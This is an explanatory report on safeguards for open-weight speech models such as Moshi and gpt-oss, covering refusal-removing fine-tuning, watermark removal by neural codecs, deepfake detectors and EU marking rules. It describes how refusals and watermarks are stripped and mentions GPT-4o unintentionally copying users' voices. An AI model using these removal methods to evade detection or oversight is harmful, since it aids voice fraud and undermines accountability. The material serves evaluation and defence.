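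Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering is better at removing knowledge than propensities. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model could learn it from almost any text.

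### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

If no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can test what the model could do without any. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reported that public disclosures gave no sign of developers running such tests thoroughly. OpenAI published a test of this kind the following month, when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss.

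Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, until it refused almost nothing, with little effect on its general ability. They then trained two copies to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser, and the other in cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles.

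The biology training raised the model's scores on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer, but it still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity training hardly helped. The model typically failed because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, and practice on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor OpenAI's closed model o3 completed any attack without hints.

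OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The second question is about marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds. OpenAI answered no to both. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before fine-tuning. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned version scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

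Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers used a version that had not learned to refuse, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of the hosted model. Real users of o3 faced refusals and monitoring, but nobody who downloads gpt-oss does. All the scores also measure only ability, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well existing defences would stop them.

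The main criticism concerns the baseline. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach is "based on a moving target", tied to internal frameworks and lacking external oversight. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this "boiling frog" problem and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

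The objection is strong against the comparison with other open models but weaker against the whole test, because the High threshold stays the same when a rival releases a model. This gives the marginal comparison the fixed upper limit it needs. However, OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether its own model had reached it and can change it later. SecureBio, an outside organization, helped with some of the measurements, but OpenAI made the decision. Open models could also reach the threshold soon, because OpenAI had started treating one of its closed models as High in biology the month before, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models follow closed ones by six to twelve months.

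Özcan and colleagues also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release. OpenAI's test had assumed such versions would appear, so this finding doesn't count against it.

The study also has a small result on filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in other ways. But the result fits with O'Brien and colleagues' findings if filtering has to remove nearly every document on a subject to work, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

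### What carries over to voice

Filtering training data works where the harm depends on knowledge that the attacker lacks, but someone cloning a voice supplies the missing information as a recording. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant passage, the models used it. Even if a developer deleted every recording of a particular actress from the training data, the model could still copy her voice from a ten-second sample, because it learned to imitate voices in general from the other speakers. Kyutai's removal of duplicates from Moshi's training data protects against the repetition of whole recordings, not against voice cloning.

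A stricter filter would leave only one speaker in the data, so the model never learned to imitate anyone else. That might be enough for a program that reads articles aloud, but a conversational model must be trained on many voices to understand its callers. The protection would probably not last either, because, unlike the scarce material on biological weapons, recordings of many speakers are easy to find or, as NVIDIA showed with PersonaPlex, to synthesise.

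Developers could in principle use unlearning to protect specific people, by training a voice-cloning model to respond to samples of their voices with a different voice. This could help public figures, whose voices a developer can collect in advance. It would not help private individuals whose voices a fraudster finds on social media, because the developer would not have trained the model to block them. The experiments on text models also give little reason to expect that such a block would survive fine-tuning by someone determined to remove it.

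Moshi is a more hopeful case than a voice cloner, because a developer could remove its ability to imitate people without making it worse at its job. But Kyutai gave Moshi its fixed voice in the last stage of training, as a learned behaviour on top of a network already trained on millions of hours of other people's speech. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, that is closer to a propensity than to missing knowledge. PersonaPlex was an unplanned test of how much fine-tuning the fixed voice could withstand. NVIDIA's researchers needed 48 processor-hours to make the model follow a voice sample, while O'Brien and colleagues used 34 processor-hours, on faster chips, without restoring the knowledge they had filtered out. Kyutai had not tried to make the fixed voice resistant to fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether a better defence is possible. Kyutai's decision to withhold the encoder of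 TTS 1.6B is closer to filtering, because it left a component out of the release.

PersonaPlex, which was fine-tuned from Moshi, may have lost some of Moshi's refusals, because fine-tuning weakens refusals in text models even when the training data is harmless. Developers who adapt either model for customer service should therefore measure again how often it refuses harmful requests before they deploy it.

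OpenAI's testing method is easier to apply to conversational models than any of the defences. Before releasing a model, a laboratory could fine-tune a copy to imitate speakers who were not in its training data, measure how often people who know those speakers accept the imitation as real, and compare the results with those of voice cloners that anyone can already download. OpenAI allowed for an attacker with millions of dollars, but the computing for PersonaPlex's final training run cost perhaps $100, so even a small laboratory could afford a realistic attack on its own model. The laboratory would also need a fixed limit, for example on how often a cloned voice may pass a bank's identity check, because with the comparison alone it could only repeat Kyutai's argument for releasing TTS 0.75B.

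## Experiments on marking and recognising synthetic speech

Fine-tuning can remove most of the safeguards in a published voice model, so another approach is to help people recognise its speech. A developer can add a watermark to the audio, an inaudible signal that a matching detector picks up. A bank or telephone company can use a general detector, which searches any recording for traces of synthesis. Kyutai studied watermarks before it released Moshi and reported the results alongside its tests of toxicity, copying and voice consistency.

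### AudioSeal and Moshi's codec

Défossez and colleagues first tried AudioSeal, an open-source tool introduced in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024). AudioSeal consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector. The generator computes a faint watermark for a finished recording, which the software then adds to the sound. The detector scores each moment of a recording for the watermark, so it can pick out a few synthetic seconds in an otherwise genuine recording. The watermark can carry a short message that identifies the model or version.

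The developers trained the generator and the detector together, rewarding the detector for locating the mark precisely and penalising the generator for changes that people would hear. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that this penalty draws on auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide a quieter one close to it in time and pitch. The generator can therefore put the mark where louder sounds hide it.

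AudioSeal's developers reported near-perfect detection after a wide range of edits. Kyutai's researchers then tested it on Moshi's speech. The table shows average detection scores, from 0 to 1, for 1,000 recordings in each condition. DAC, which the researchers call RVQGAN, is another neural codec.

| Treatment of the audio | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 0.0855 | 0.2474 |
| Marked, unchanged | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
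| Marked, noise added | 0.7093 | 0.9019 |
| Marked, compressed and rebuilt with DAC | 0.1101 | 0.2662 |
| Marked, compressed and rebuilt with Mimi | 0.0805 | 0.2404 |

Noise weakened the mark, but a longer recording largely made up for it. Moshi's own codec, Mimi, erased the mark. Marked ten-second clips passed through Mimi scored slightly lower on average than clips that never had a mark. Mimi works at 24,000 samples a second and AudioSeal at 16,000, so the researchers had to convert the audio twice. The conversion is unlikely to explain the loss, because the version of DAC they used works at AudioSeal's rate and also removed nearly all of the mark.

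These averages don't show how often the detector would be wrong. An average of 0.7093 could mean that it found the mark clearly in most of the noisy clips and missed it in the rest, or gave them all middling scores. The scores aren't probabilities. The average for unmarked audio nearly triples as recordings lengthen from ten seconds to a minute, so an operator might need a different threshold for each length.

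Mimi removes the mark because low-bitrate codecs save space by discarding as much as they can of the detail that listeners don't need, and an inaudible mark consists of such detail. Mimi uses 1,100 bits a second, about 350 times fewer than the 384,000 that uncompressed 16-bit audio takes at 24,000 samples a second. Its decoder generates a new waveform from the tokens alone. Kyutai's researchers also trained Mimi to sound right to a listener rather than to reproduce the original waveform closely, so nothing in its training preserved the mark.

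MP3 compression also discards inaudible detail, but much less of it. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports a test in which AudioSeal's detector found every mark after MP3 compression at 32,000 bits a second, about 29 times Mimi's bitrate.

Anyone can download Mimi and use it to remove an AudioSeal mark without understanding how the mark works. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) warns that online platforms may also accidentally strip watermarks from synthetic audio if they start using neural codecs.

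### Marking the choice of tokens

Kyutai's researchers next tried to put the mark in Moshi's choice of tokens, using a method from text models that slightly biases the random part of each choice. In one version, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the possible tokens count as "green", and the software makes the green ones slightly more likely. A detector with the key works out the green half at each position and counts how many tokens belong to it.

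Suppose the detector examines 400 tokens. In unmarked audio, about 200 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If the detector counts 260 green tokens, that is six standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen without a mark.

The detector receives only sound, however, so it has to turn that back into tokens. Mimi often produces different tokens from the ones Moshi chose, even if nobody has altered the recording. The table shows how many tokens stayed the same in 1,000 one-minute recordings. Level 1 is the token that mainly carries the words.

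| Treatment of the audio | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded and re-encoded with Mimi | 76.6% | 55.0% | 35.2% | 26.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, with a shift of 40 milliseconds | 48.3% | 26.7% | 13.7% | 10.2% | 15.0% |
| The same, with DAC compression but no shift | 74.1% | 40.9% | 19.8% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| With both | 45.0% | 19.7% | 11.3% | 8.6% | 11.2% |

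The finer levels are less stable because, in residual quantisation, one changed token affects those that follow. A shift in time does a lot of damage because Mimi then divides the sound into different frames. Someone can cause such a shift by trimming the start of a recording, without knowing that it is marked.

The losses also compound, because the detector needs the right preceding tokens to work out which half was green. If first-level tokens survive independently, a token and the one before it both survive about 59% of the time (0.766²), and a run of three survives about 45% of the time. At the eighth level, even a pair survives only about 9% of the time. When the detector has the wrong context, the token is green half the time by chance. If the method uses two preceding tokens at the first level, the 60 extra green tokens in the example fall to about 27, or 2.7 standard deviations. Roughly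 one unmarked recording in 290 would score that high by chance, which is too many for a company that checks millions of calls.

A shorter context would make the mark more stable, but the software would then keep favouring the same tokens, which Défossez and colleagues found made degenerate audio much more likely. They considered the attempt a negative result and suggested marking only the first levels, or training the codec to return the same tokens after re-encoding and to tolerate small shifts in time. Moshi's text could carry the mark instead, but a short conversation has too few words, and the detector would need an accurate transcript.

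Other researchers have since tried similar ideas on Moshi. According to *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), the WMAR method fine-tunes Mimi so that more tokens survive decoding and re-encoding. That study marks only the first four levels of Moshi's speech and tests the mark through up to eight rounds of decoding and re-encoding, with Mimi or other codecs. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) tested another token mark on 500 Moshi recordings from each of two sets of prompts and reports very high detection rates with very few false alarms. Kyutai's negative result therefore no longer settles whether a token mark can work on Moshi. But the developers ran these tests on their own methods, and outside tests of tamper-resistant text models found weaknesses that those models' developers had missed.

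### A mark the user can leave out

Even a mark that survives every codec doesn't help if the user never adds it. AudioSeal adds its mark after the model has generated the audio, and the code that picks each token adds a token mark. After an open release, both steps run in software on the user's computer, and the weights work just as well without them. Défossez and colleagues cite the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose watermark a user could switch off by commenting out one line of code.

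Défossez and colleagues consider it promising to watermark the recordings before training, so that the model learns to reproduce the mark along with the speech. Its output would then trigger the detector without a separate marking step that a user could delete. They cite one study that could detect when a text model had learned from watermarked text, and another that applied the idea to audio.

This method would be hard to apply to Moshi, which learns from Mimi's tokens rather than from the sound itself. If Kyutai had marked the training recordings with AudioSeal, Mimi would have erased the marks before training began, so the method would need a mark that survives the codec. Even that mark might not survive fine-tuning on unmarked recordings, given how easily NVIDIA changed Moshi's voice. A user might also remove it by passing the finished speech through a different codec.

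A developer could also build the mark into the decoder that turns tokens into sound. This would come too late for Moshi, because anyone can keep using the unmarked decoder that Kyutai has already published.

### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests found problems similar to those Kyutai had with AudioSeal on Moshi. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* tested several watermarks added to finished speech, and none withstood every class of alteration. Neural codecs, noise-removal programs and vocoders, which generate a waveform from a compact description of a sound, all removed marks effectively while keeping the sound quality high. Detection generally fell as the codec's bitrate fell. The marks had different weaknesses, so an attacker could also combine several alterations.

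*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) attributes the problem to most methods putting the mark in the waveform or in a map of its frequencies over time. A neural codec regenerates both. Several recent methods therefore put the mark in a codec's internal representation. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* compared one of these, DeltaMark, with AudioSeal and an older method, WavMark. The table shows the percentage of marks each detector found after kinds of compression that DeltaMark had not been trained on.

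| Compression | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| AAC | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DAC, setting q9 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 0 |
| DAC, setting q8 | 98.7 | 76.7 | 0 |
| DAC, setting q7 | 96.5 | 55.2 | 0 |
| TiCodec | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

AudioSeal did much better against DAC here than in Kyutai's test, where DAC compression removed nearly all trace of the mark. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used different settings and measures, but they show that calling a watermark "robust to neural codecs" means little without naming the codec and its settings. For example, a developer who had tested only DAC at q9 would think AudioSeal fairly safe.

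DeltaMark's advantage comes with false alarms on 0.2% to 1.0% of unmarked recordings, while AudioSeal raised none in the same tests. At a rate of 0.3%, a million unmarked calls would produce 3,000 false alarms.

*NeuMark* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that puts the mark in the representation of the SpeechTokenizer codec. AudioSeal remained highly competitive under ordinary signal processing but degraded severely under neural codecs, where NeuMark kept more of its mark. Every method had difficulty with changes in playback speed and with WavTokenizer, a codec with extreme compression.

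A developer can also train the watermarking network on many examples of codec damage. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that training against either Mimi or another efficient codec, SNAC, also helped against other codecs, possibly because severe compression forces the network to put the mark in a more essential part of the signal. But marks trained against one of these two codecs did not survive the other. The researchers did not test vocoders or noise removal, and they caution that other efficient codecs may still defeat the mark.

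The defender is at a disadvantage because a watermark has to withstand codecs that appear after the audio is in circulation, while an attacker needs only one codec that removes it. Nobody can strengthen the mark in recordings that people have already shared, and users who keep an old version of the marking tool will still produce the weaker mark.

Watermarks are still useful for speech from people who have no reason to remove them. A news agency could trace a clip to a particular service, and a researcher could keep synthetic recordings out of a training set. But the absence of a mark is almost no evidence that a voice is human. Nor does a mark prove that speech is synthetic if the mark's generator is public, as AudioSeal's is, because anyone can add the mark to a genuine recording to discredit it.

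### Detectors without a mark

General detectors don't depend on the cooperation of the voice model's developer. Researchers train a classifier to tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones, then apply it to new recordings. The AudioSeal paper calls this passive detection and reports that AudioSeal performed far better. That advantage applies only to synthetic speech that carries AudioSeal's mark, and a fraudster's speech probably won't carry it.

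Detectors of synthetic speech learn the traces left by the generators in their training data, and their main weakness is that a new generator may leave different ones. ASVspoof 2021, an international contest for such detectors, tested this problem and telephone audio in separate tasks. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses synthetic speech as often as it raises false alarms on genuine speech. The lowest rate was about 1.3% for speech sent over telephone and internet-call systems, and about 15.6% for a more varied collection from more than 100 generators, compressed like online media. The tasks differed in several ways, but telephone transmission alone was clearly the lesser difficulty.

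The contest predates today's voice cloners. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a more recent test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from fakes that people had shared online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on this measure than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

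Researchers can generate training examples with a published model, but these solve only part of this problem. They don't cover every version that users later fine-tune, or closed voice-cloning models.

### What listeners can hear

Most people who receive a call have no detector and rely on their ears. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played real voices and AI-generated copies to listeners. The listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real, they recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time.

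Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 80 voices, half of them human. Listeners judged 62% of the human voices to be human, compared with 58% of the clones and only 41% of the synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person. If they heard equal numbers of human voices and clones, they would be right about 52% of the time, since they correctly judged 62% of the human voices and 42% of the clones. This is hardly better than guessing. Other researchers had found that people judge artificial faces to be human more often than real ones, which is the "hyperrealism" the title refers to, but Lavan and colleagues did not find this effect for voices.

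Recognising a synthetic voice could be easier or harder in a real call than in these experiments. The listeners heard recordings and could not ask questions, whereas a grandfather can ask his supposed granddaughter something only she would know. But the listeners also knew that some voices might be artificial. Someone who hears a relative crying has no such warning and may be thinking about the emergency rather than the sound of the voice.

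### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector performs poorly when synthetic speech is rare. Suppose a telephone company screens a million calls, and 1 in 1,000 is synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic calls and raises a false alarm on 2% of the human ones.

| | Calls | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 950 |
| Human | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,930 |

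Only 950 of the 20,930 alerts, or about 4.5%, are right. If the company blocked every flagged call, it would cut off about 21 people for each synthetic voice it stopped. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. With the 15.6% equal error rate from ASVspoof's more varied task, about 0.5% of alerts would be right.

A synthetic call also isn't necessarily fraudulent, since the caller may be a company's automated agent or a person who has lost their voice. If 50 of the 1,000 synthetic calls were fraudulent and the detector caught them at the same rate as the rest, about 1 alert in 440 would be for a fraudulent call.

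The same detector is much more useful when there is a reason for suspicion. Suppose a bank checks only callers who ask to send a large sum to a new account, and 1 in 10 of these voices is synthetic. Out of 1,000 such calls, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic voices and 18 of the 900 real ones, so 84% of alerts would be correct. The bank could then phone the customer back on a known number, which takes little effort when the alert is false.

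### The European duty to mark generated audio

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. A provider is, roughly, anyone who develops a system and offers it under their own name, even for free. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the costs and the state of the art.

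A permissive licence does not remove this duty. The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems, but Article 2(12) excludes those that fall under Article 50 from the exemption. The European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), change other paragraphs of Articles 2 and 50 but leave both rules as they were.

It is less clear how the duty applies to weights alone. Article 50(2) covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. A company that builds a telephone agent on Moshi and sells it in the EU is clearly a provider. Kyutai also published code for running Moshi and a program for talking to it, which makes the release look more like a system. But the Act defines placing a system on the market in terms of commercial activity, and a non-profit laboratory could argue that free publication for research is not commercial.

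Under the amended timetable, systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must comply with the marking duty by 2 December 2026, while those that arrive on or after 2 August must comply from that date, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The December 2026 deadline would apply to Moshi, Pocket TTS and PersonaPlex if they count as systems on the market. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but this does not affect the marking duty.

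The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help providers comply, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). The code is voluntary. The law firm PLMJ lists the code's main measures as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark that is hard to remove, preferably one built into the model. The code also mentions logging and fingerprinting, but these are not sufficient on their own.

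Each measure has problems with speech from an open-weight model. A telephone call transmits the sound of a recording but not its metadata. Fingerprinting ends when users run the model themselves, as it did for Moshi after the demo. Users may also be able to leave out the watermark or erase it with a codec. The code's preference for marks inside the model fits Kyutai's suggestion about training data, but the amending regulation states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. Under the new Article 50(7), the Commission must assess whether the code is adequate and may set binding common rules if it is not (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text).

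Article 50(2) doesn't specify how hard it must be for a user to disable the marking. A new ban in the same regulation, which applies from 2 December 2026, is more explicit about modification. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate material, including audio, of real people without their consent. Systems intended for other purposes are also covered if they can foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. Commenting out one line of code would hardly count as significant modification. Whether a watermark complies with Article 50(2) depends on how regulators interpret "robust" and "technically feasible", and a developer could cite the codec experiments as evidence that no available mark meets a strict standard.

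## What outside researchers can check in open and closed speech models

Other researchers could improve on Kyutai's watermarking experiments because they could download Moshi and its codec and run the tests themselves. Supporters of open release expect this kind of checking to make models safer. Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine a speech model's outputs and internal workings, but not its training data or the records of how people use it, which an auditor may also want to see.

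| What the auditor examines | Hosted service | Open weights | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, through the provider's filters and for as long as it offers that version | Yes, with any settings and on a version that never changes | Yes, as with open weights |
| Internal workings | Only if the provider grants access | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Whatever the developer chooses to describe | Whatever the developer chooses to describe | A detailed description, and the data itself where the developer can share it |
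| Records of use | The provider has them and decides who sees them | Each operator has its own, and nobody has them all | As with open weights |

Even a fully open release may not let an actress search the training recordings for her own voice, because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI allows a developer to withhold data that it cannot share.

### What is public about Moshi's training audio

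Kyutai has disclosed the size of Moshi's main audio collection, 7 million hours, but not where the recordings came from. Défossez and colleagues do say that the 2,000 hours of telephone calls came from Fisher, a research corpus that other laboratories can license. For more than 99.9% of the hours of real speech, outsiders cannot find out who was talking.

Access to the weights makes up for this only slightly. To test whether Moshi was trained on a certain podcast, a researcher could play it the first few seconds and see whether it continues with the rest. An exact continuation would be strong evidence that it was, but a failure would mean little, because Kyutai removed the most repeated recordings and models rarely memorise what they have seen only once.

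OpenAI discloses no more about the training data for its closed voice models. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, mentions public and licensed data up to October 2023. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the full-duplex models that succeeded it, also mentions data from users and human trainers. Neither card gives the hours of audio or lists the recordings, so openness has made little difference to what researchers can check about these models' training data.

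### Why Moshi starts talking in a silent room

Moshi may start talking again after a minute or two of silence, for example while a caller has put the phone down to look for a prescription. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (Nishi, 2026) investigates this fault in Moshi and in PersonaPlex, NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of it. The fault affects reliability more than safety, but the investigation is a good example of what researchers can do with access to a model's weights.

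Each model first answered a request for a one-sentence joke, then received five minutes of digital silence (3,750 frames in which every audio value was zero). Moshi started talking again in 12 of 40 runs (30%) and PersonaPlex in 11 of 40 (27.5%), typically after nearly three minutes.

Anyone with access to a hosted service could count such failures, but explaining them is harder. The model may have a tiny chance of speaking in every frame, which adds up over thousands of frames. Or its growing record of its own silence, on which it bases each new prediction, may suddenly make speech very likely. Software that bars improbable tokens could prevent the first kind of failure but not the second.

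Nishi settled the question by reading the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible next text token. If *h*ₜ is the combined probability of all tokens that are words at frame *t*, the chance that the model has spoken before frame *T* is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₜ₌*T*₋₁)

A constant *h* would have to be about 1 in 10,500 to produce speech in 30% of five-minute runs. In all 23 cases, the probability was at most 1 in 2.9 billion one frame before the model spoke and at least 96% in the next frame, 80 milliseconds later. The accumulated chance of speech before that frame never exceeded 1 in 2.9 million, so the first explanation fails.

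The second explanation is correct but incomplete. The input never changed, so the jump must have come from the history the model had built up. But Nishi did not trace which parts of the network produce the jump or what in the history triggers it.

To stop the unwanted speech, Nishi left the weights and the network's internal values alone and changed what the model heard. The software saved the model's state just before the user's request and ran two copies from that point, one with the request and one with silence in its place. It made the second copy follow the same text as the first. Whenever the first copy was about to start speaking, the software compared the two predictions, *p* with the user's speech and *q* without it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

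*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *D* is zero if muting the user doesn't change the prediction, and the more the prediction changes, the larger *D* is. If *D* was below a set threshold, the software treated the speech as unprompted and blocked it.

Nishi chose the threshold using 100 runs per model and tested it on another 400 that had faint microphone noise instead of digital silence. The percentages in the table are lower confidence bounds, so the true rates are probably higher.

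| | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted starts in 400 runs | 225 | 95 |
| Unprompted starts blocked | at least 98.68% | at least 96.90% |
| Genuine replies kept | at least 98.82% | at least 99.25% |

These bounds imply that the method blocked all 320 unprompted starts and lost one of 800 genuine replies. The counts also suggest that NVIDIA's fine-tuning helped more than Nishi says. Nishi calls PersonaPlex only marginally better behaved than Moshi, based on the 40 silent runs. With noise, PersonaPlex spoke unprompted in 24% of runs and Moshi in 56%.

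Nishi tested only one spoken request and one microphone, with noise about 77 decibels quieter than the speech, far below the noise in an ordinary room. The software was also told in advance where the request began. Nishi notes that the method could block a proper reply if a user said "Speak in ten seconds; ignore me until then" and kept talking, because muting only the latest speech would leave the original request in place. The comparison took less than 61 milliseconds in 95% of cases, which is fast enough for live use, but the test used an expensive graphics card and ran two copies of the model.

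The same technique could answer questions more relevant to safety, such as whether Moshi responds to distress in a caller's voice, which Kyutai's tests did not show. A researcher could play one copy of the model a frightened voice and the other a calm voice saying the same words, then measure how much their predictions differ.

### Testing conversation from outside

Researchers can compare how open and closed systems behave in conversation without access to their internals. In *DuplexAct-Bench*, Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 12 full-duplex systems on 1,290 trials in English and Chinese, running seven locally and reaching five through remote interfaces. No system did well throughout. When the task required silence, Moshi stayed quiet in 7.5% of trials, whether the instruction came before or during the session. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Native Audio stayed quiet in 76.3% of trials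 when the instruction came before the session and 80.0% when it came during the session.

In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) played each system recordings of unscripted conversations between people, each up to a point where the speaker paused mid-turn and the human listener had stayed silent. The table shows how the systems behaved at 300 such pauses. In the remaining cases, the systems produced no words or no usable audio.

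| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (open) | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| PersonaPlex (open) | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT Realtime, default setting (hosted) | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (hosted) | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice (hosted) | 0% | 7% | 86% |

Moshi was the best of these models at staying quiet during a brief pause, but in the other study it usually spoke when the task required silence. A developer who tested only one kind of silence would misjudge it.

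The hosted results reflect the software around the models as much as the models themselves. In these configurations, the provider's software requests a reply once the user has been silent for a fixed time. When Bastani and Modarressi shortened that time for GPT Realtime from 500 to 300 milliseconds, the share of pauses in which it spoke rose from 17% to 26%. Grok spoke in few pauses mainly because it was slow, so its words arrived after the person had started speaking again.

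Access also affected the memory test. The hosted systems correctly answered 41% to 60% of questions about something said earlier, and the open models 17% to 22%. But the hosted interfaces accepted the earlier conversation only as text, while the open models received it as audio, so the gap may reflect the difficulty of processing speech as well as of remembering. The open models also failed most of the general-knowledge questions used as a control, so many of their errors were failures to answer at all.

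Anyone can repeat the tests on the same Moshi weights five years from now. Bastani and Modarressi identify the Grok model only by a label for the latest version, and xAI can change which model that label refers to. Bastani and Modarressi published every system's output, so others can check the scoring even if they can no longer run the same Grok model.

### When GPT-4o imitated its user

Some findings about speech models have come only from the companies that run them. While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI observed rare cases in which the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's own. The company gave more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, access to successive versions of the model between March and June.

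OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use voices it had prepared with actors, and added a classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and cuts off the output if it does not match the chosen one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, so one alarm in 25 was false. That share would be higher if deviations were rarer in real conversations than in the test. OpenAI acknowledged that the system ended more conversations than necessary in other languages.

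OpenAI did not say how often the model imitated users, how many samples it tested, what made a deviation meaningful, or what caused the imitation. GPT-4o took its assigned voice from a sample in its instructions, as PersonaPlex does, so it could evidently copy a voice from audio it had just received. The user's voice was also in the conversation, and the model may sometimes have copied that voice instead.

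Outsiders cannot easily investigate further, because the classifier blocks the output they would need to study. A user who never hears an imitation cannot tell whether the model has stopped producing them or the classifier has blocked them all. But anyone can repeat Kyutai's voice-consistency test on Moshi and add callers who try to change the model's voice.

OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that interruptions, background noise and echoes made GPT-4o's safeguards less reliable.

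OpenAI has since published less about imitation. In July 2026, it reported that its testers had found the GPT-Live models' handling of voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". It gave no figures and did not say whether the models ever unintentionally imitated a user's voice.

### Emotional reliance on a voice assistant

OpenAI's testers also noticed people talking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, and the company promised to study this further. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined ChatGPT usage records with a randomised trial.

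For the first part, the researchers used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. The researchers compared randomly chosen users of Advanced Voice Mode with heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day. They then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. Most of these people rarely showed any given sign. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

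In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. This could mean that talking aloud makes people more emotional, or that people who want an emotional conversation choose to talk aloud. Researchers cannot tell which from usage records, because users pick the mode themselves.

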